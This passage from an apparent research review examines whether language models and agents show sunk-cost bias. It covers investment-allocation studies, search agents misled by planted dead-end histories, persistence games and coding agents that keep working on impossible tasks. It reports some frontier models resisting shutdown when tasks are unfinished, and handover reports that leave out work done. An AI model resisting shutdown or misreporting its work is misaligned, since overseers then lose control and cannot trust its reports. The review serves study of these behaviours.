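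When the original division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. When the division had done well, the model gave it about $14 million in both cases. So the model gave less to a failing division, and slightly less still when it had made the original choice, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

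The first investment was $10 million in every trial, so the experiment tests the effects of responsibility and results, not of the amount spent. It still bears on sunk costs, because an agent influenced by its own sunk costs should have given more money to the division it had chosen. However, the prompt also told the responsible model that its job depended on sound judgement, which might have made it more cautious.

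In a second set of 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported putting more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money out of a failing division only 12.6 per cent of the time, and out of a successful one 85.8 per cent. A simple preference for the better prospect does not easily explain this difference.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. In 500 trials, all following a bad result, the pair escalated 99.2 per cent of the time as equals and 46.2 per cent of the time when one decided and the other only advised. The exact figures are doubtful, because the average allocations reported for the two arrangements don't fit the overall average. The earlier investment didn't vary between the arrangements, so sunk costs can't explain the difference. The equals may have found it easier to agree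 than to argue.

The last 2,000 trials put the model under several pressures at once. It played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades and was now going through a divorce, with a child's university fees to pay. On average, it gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the executive also held stock options tied to the division, which gave even someone who ignored past investment a reason to support it. Barkett and colleagues ran no version that left out the long history or the options, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

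*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of past spending. The model, gpt-oss-120B, read short business stories with and without a sentence about an earlier investment. The study's twelve conditions varied whether the stories were textbook or invented, whether the model was told which effect the study was about, and whether it was given an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. In nine conditions the sentence made no difference, and in the other three it changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points. Earlier studies found a difference of about 35 points in people.

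When Bose told the same model that it was taking part in Asch's conformity study, in which a group confidently gives a wrong answer, the model went along with the group 83 per cent of the time. It never did so when the prompt left out the study's name. Naming the sunk-cost study had no such effect.

This is good evidence against a large sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, but the stories could have missed a moderate one. The model was told that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. For an agent with λ = 0.25 that has spent 36, quitting feels like a loss of 9. It would therefore continue with a project expected to lose 5, which an unbiased agent would abandon. Both agents would abandon a project expected to lose 50, so the bias would show only in a closer decision.

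Bose cites a separate study that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight other models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on problems that included sunk-cost stories, but its scores combine sunk cost with three other biases, so they don't isolate the sunk-cost effect.

### Ten steps down a dead end

A model that answers a question about an imaginary investment hasn't done any work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied a situation much closer to an agent's ordinary work. They gave agents a search tool, a small collection of invented documents and a question that took four documents to answer.

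One question asked which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. The correct trail led through a visiting delegation to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail led from the organising committee through a woman called Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted ten searches and their results into its history, as if it had already made them. In the dead-end version, the searches followed the wrong route. In the neutral version, the history had the same structure and almost the same length, but the searches returned irrelevant documents. Either way, the agent then had twelve tool calls of its own. They counted a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the right route.

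The experiment used 200 questions per model. It covered nine models and left out a tenth, Claude Fable 5, because its safety filter rejected invented histories. With no history, all nine switched every time. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model switched after each kind of history.

| Model | Neutral history | Dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 |
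| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87 | 23.5 |

The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of the nine models. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points in seven of them and 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next. The neutral history was just as long but affected only Qwen3-Next, so length alone can't explain the drop.

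### Cost or context?

Xiao and Yu present this as a test for sunk costs, and a sunk-cost effect could account for the difference even though both histories contained ten steps. If agents responded to the total they had spent, the two histories would have had the same effect. But people usually feel bound to the particular thing they invested in. Someone who has paid for an opera ticket feels pressure to go to the opera, not to go out in general. Ten steps along one trail are likewise an investment in that trail.

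Several other things could also explain the result. The dead-end history mentioned Ilsa Kalvane, so the obvious next step was to search for more about her, whereas the neutral history suggested no particular search. The trail also wasn't labeled as a dead end, so the agent may have mistaken it for usable progress, as a newcomer reading the same history might have.

The instructions may also have encouraged it. They told the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off, and only the dead-end history ended with a trail to follow. The measure also counts an agent as not switching if it answers without searching again. An agent that mistook Meridian Analytics for the answer would stop there because it thought it had finished, not because it was reluctant to waste ten steps.

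In one comparison that bears directly on the sunk-cost reading, Xiao and Yu presented the dead-end steps as written notes and told the agent that either it or a previous assistant had done the work. An agent that honours its own sunk costs should be slower to abandon its own work than a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's, which is the opposite of a sunk-cost effect and could be chance.

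This result is weaker than it looks. The agent hadn't done the work in either case, and a single sentence about who did it may have little effect on a language model. For three of the models, the two descriptions produced identical switching rates, which suggests that nearly every agent switched under both. That would leave little room for ownership to affect the rate.

Xiao and Yu also tested histories with two and five dead-end steps. In Qwen3-Next, the drop was already large after two. This fits a model that continues whatever course is in its context better than one that becomes less likely to change course as steps accumulate, although a strong enough sunk-cost effect could also appear early.

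They also let agents do the work themselves, by rigging the first five pages of search results to favour the dead end. In runs that reached a sixth, unrigged search, most models switched about 80 per cent of the time or more. Qwen3-Next switched in 96 per cent of these runs, compared with 23.5 per cent after the planted history. But only 25 of its 200 runs got that far. The others had already stopped, so those 25 may have been the runs in which the model was most likely to keep looking anyway. The same selection problem complicates the experiments on waiting mice and rats.

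The evidence suggests that the text in an agent's history influences it more than a concern for wasted effort does. In Cheng and colleagues' work on failed attempts, models' new answers resembled an old mistake even when it was labelled as wrong. Xiao and Yu's experiment shows that a record of dead-end work can keep an agent on the wrong track, but not that the agent cares what the work cost, because they didn't test different stated costs for the searches with the same history.

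### Stubbornness with little invested

In both Bose's stories and Xiao and Yu's searches, changing course destroyed nothing useful. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which changing course does destroy progress. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind at a time. Each turn offers a different number of each animal. Taking more of the same kind adds to the net, while taking another kind discards what was already there. Full nets earn points.

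A player with a nearly full net therefore has good reason to stay with the same animal even when another is more plentiful. The scoring accounts for this by calculating what switching is worth, including the loss of the current net, and finding the point at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player scores 0, and a positive score means the player stays when switching would be better.

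| Player | Average persistence score |
|---|---|
| People | 3.17 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it hardly ever switched animals. It kept its first choice throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other ten.

Most of these models persisted more than the progress in their nets could justify, but sunk costs are not the only possible explanation. Because the contents of the net grow with the turns spent filling it, we can't tell from the game whether the models were responding to past turns, preferred full nets, or estimated future offers poorly.

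The main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues suggests that some models simply tend to repeat their choices. Players tried to discover the recipes for six potions. Each turn they chose which potion to brew, and they could switch without losing anything. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 per cent of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7 per cent of turns. A model that repeats itself this much when it has nothing to lose by switching will look committed to its earlier choices in almost any test of persistence.

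Coding agents can also keep going when they should stop, even after very little work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software-repair tasks and introduced faults into the working environment. Some faults, such as a lack of permission to change the files, made the task impossible without outside help. For each of the 19,371 runs, the study used fixed rules to mark the step, if any, at which the agent had seen enough to identify the kind of fault.

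When a task needed outside help, agents almost always reached the step that required it, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34 per cent of runs continued until the 80-step budget ran out. Those agents could have ended the task earlier and reported that they hadn't been able to test their work.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it for faults the agent couldn't fix. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7 per cent, and the average number of further calls fell to 17.5. With or without the tool, agents had taken an average of 7.5 steps by the time they had enough evidence, so the work already done can't explain why agents without the tool persisted so much longer. A more likely explanation is that models trained to complete tasks treat stopping as a failure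 unless someone tells them it's acceptable.

The effect varied greatly between models. Kimi K2.5 used up its budget 73 percentage points less often with the tool, whereas Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. A few agents also became too quick to give up. Ten runs ended in a handover with no repair, although the fault would have cleared after another attempt.

Nearly all the handover reports explained what was blocking the work, but 36 per cent gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. This is weak evidence that agents pay little attention to their own progress, since an agent concerned about losing it would probably have made sure its successor knew about it.

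### Giving up a plan and accepting a stop

All of these experiments test whether an agent will choose to change course. They don't show whether an agent that can't abandon a failing plan would also resist being stopped, because different things are at stake in the two choices.

Suppose that at hour 9 of the ten-hour job, the agent learns that its method needs three more hours and finds another that needs only one. Switching raises its continuation value from 88 to 96, so it should drop the old method at once. It would now lose 96 if terminated. We can't infer from its readiness to change methods how it would respond to termination, because even an agent that changes plans freely can have strong reason to object to losing the payment.

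The reverse is also possible. An agent stuck on a hopeless task loses nothing by being interrupted, even if it would never give up on its own. It might welcome the interruption, like the trapped agent in the extension of Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The choices also differ in who makes them. When a plan is failing, the agent has to notice the evidence and decide what it means. A stop order makes that judgement unnecessary, and language models are extensively trained to follow instructions. The coding agents that continued for 39 more calls had not been asked to stop, and some of them might have stopped immediately if a user had asked.

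Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) studied interruption itself in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models with unfinished tasks did not always accept shutdown. Results varied widely between models and depended on how clearly the instructions asked for compliance and where in the prompt those instructions appeared. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined one such case and found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

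This sensitivity to wording suggests that much of the behaviour came from conflicting instructions, which left the models unsure whether to finish the task or stop. The behaviour isn't evidence about sunk costs in particular, because a model with an unfinished task has both past effort and something to lose. The same is true of the behaviour in *ShutdownMod*, where some models mentioned nearly finished work when they carried on.

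### The missing comparison

The three-factor test would separate work invested from progress at risk. The table shows what the existing studies varied.

| Study | What changed | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues | Who made the first investment, its results and the model's role | How to divide new money |
| Bose | Whether the story mentioned an earlier investment | Whether to continue a project |
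| Xiao and Yu | The amount, content and ownership of earlier searches | Where to search next |
| Molinaro and colleagues | The offers and the contents of the net | Whether to keep the same goal |
| Chen and colleagues | The type of fault and the option of handing over | Whether to keep working |
| Schlatter and colleagues | The model and the instructions about shutdown | Whether to accept shutdown |

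Bose varied past work while keeping the future the same, as did Xiao and Yu, but neither study interrupted the agent. Schlatter and colleagues studied interruption, but they report differences between models and between instructions, not between amounts of completed work. So none of the six studies tests whether an agent resists interruption more because it has invested more.

Bose's null result doesn't show that agents ignore sunk costs when someone interrupts them. The studies of failing plans give a reason to doubt that sunk costs would have a large effect there, since the one that isolated past spending found no effect. But the effect could differ when the agent has done real work and someone else ends it.

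Xiao and Yu's method would need only modest changes to test whether agents try harder to avoid interruption when they have already spent more. An experimenter could give every agent the same notes and the same twelve remaining calls, but tell some agents that the notes took two searches to produce and others that the notes took ten. The experimenter would then announce a restart that leaves the notes intact, and let each agent give up some of its remaining calls to avoid it.
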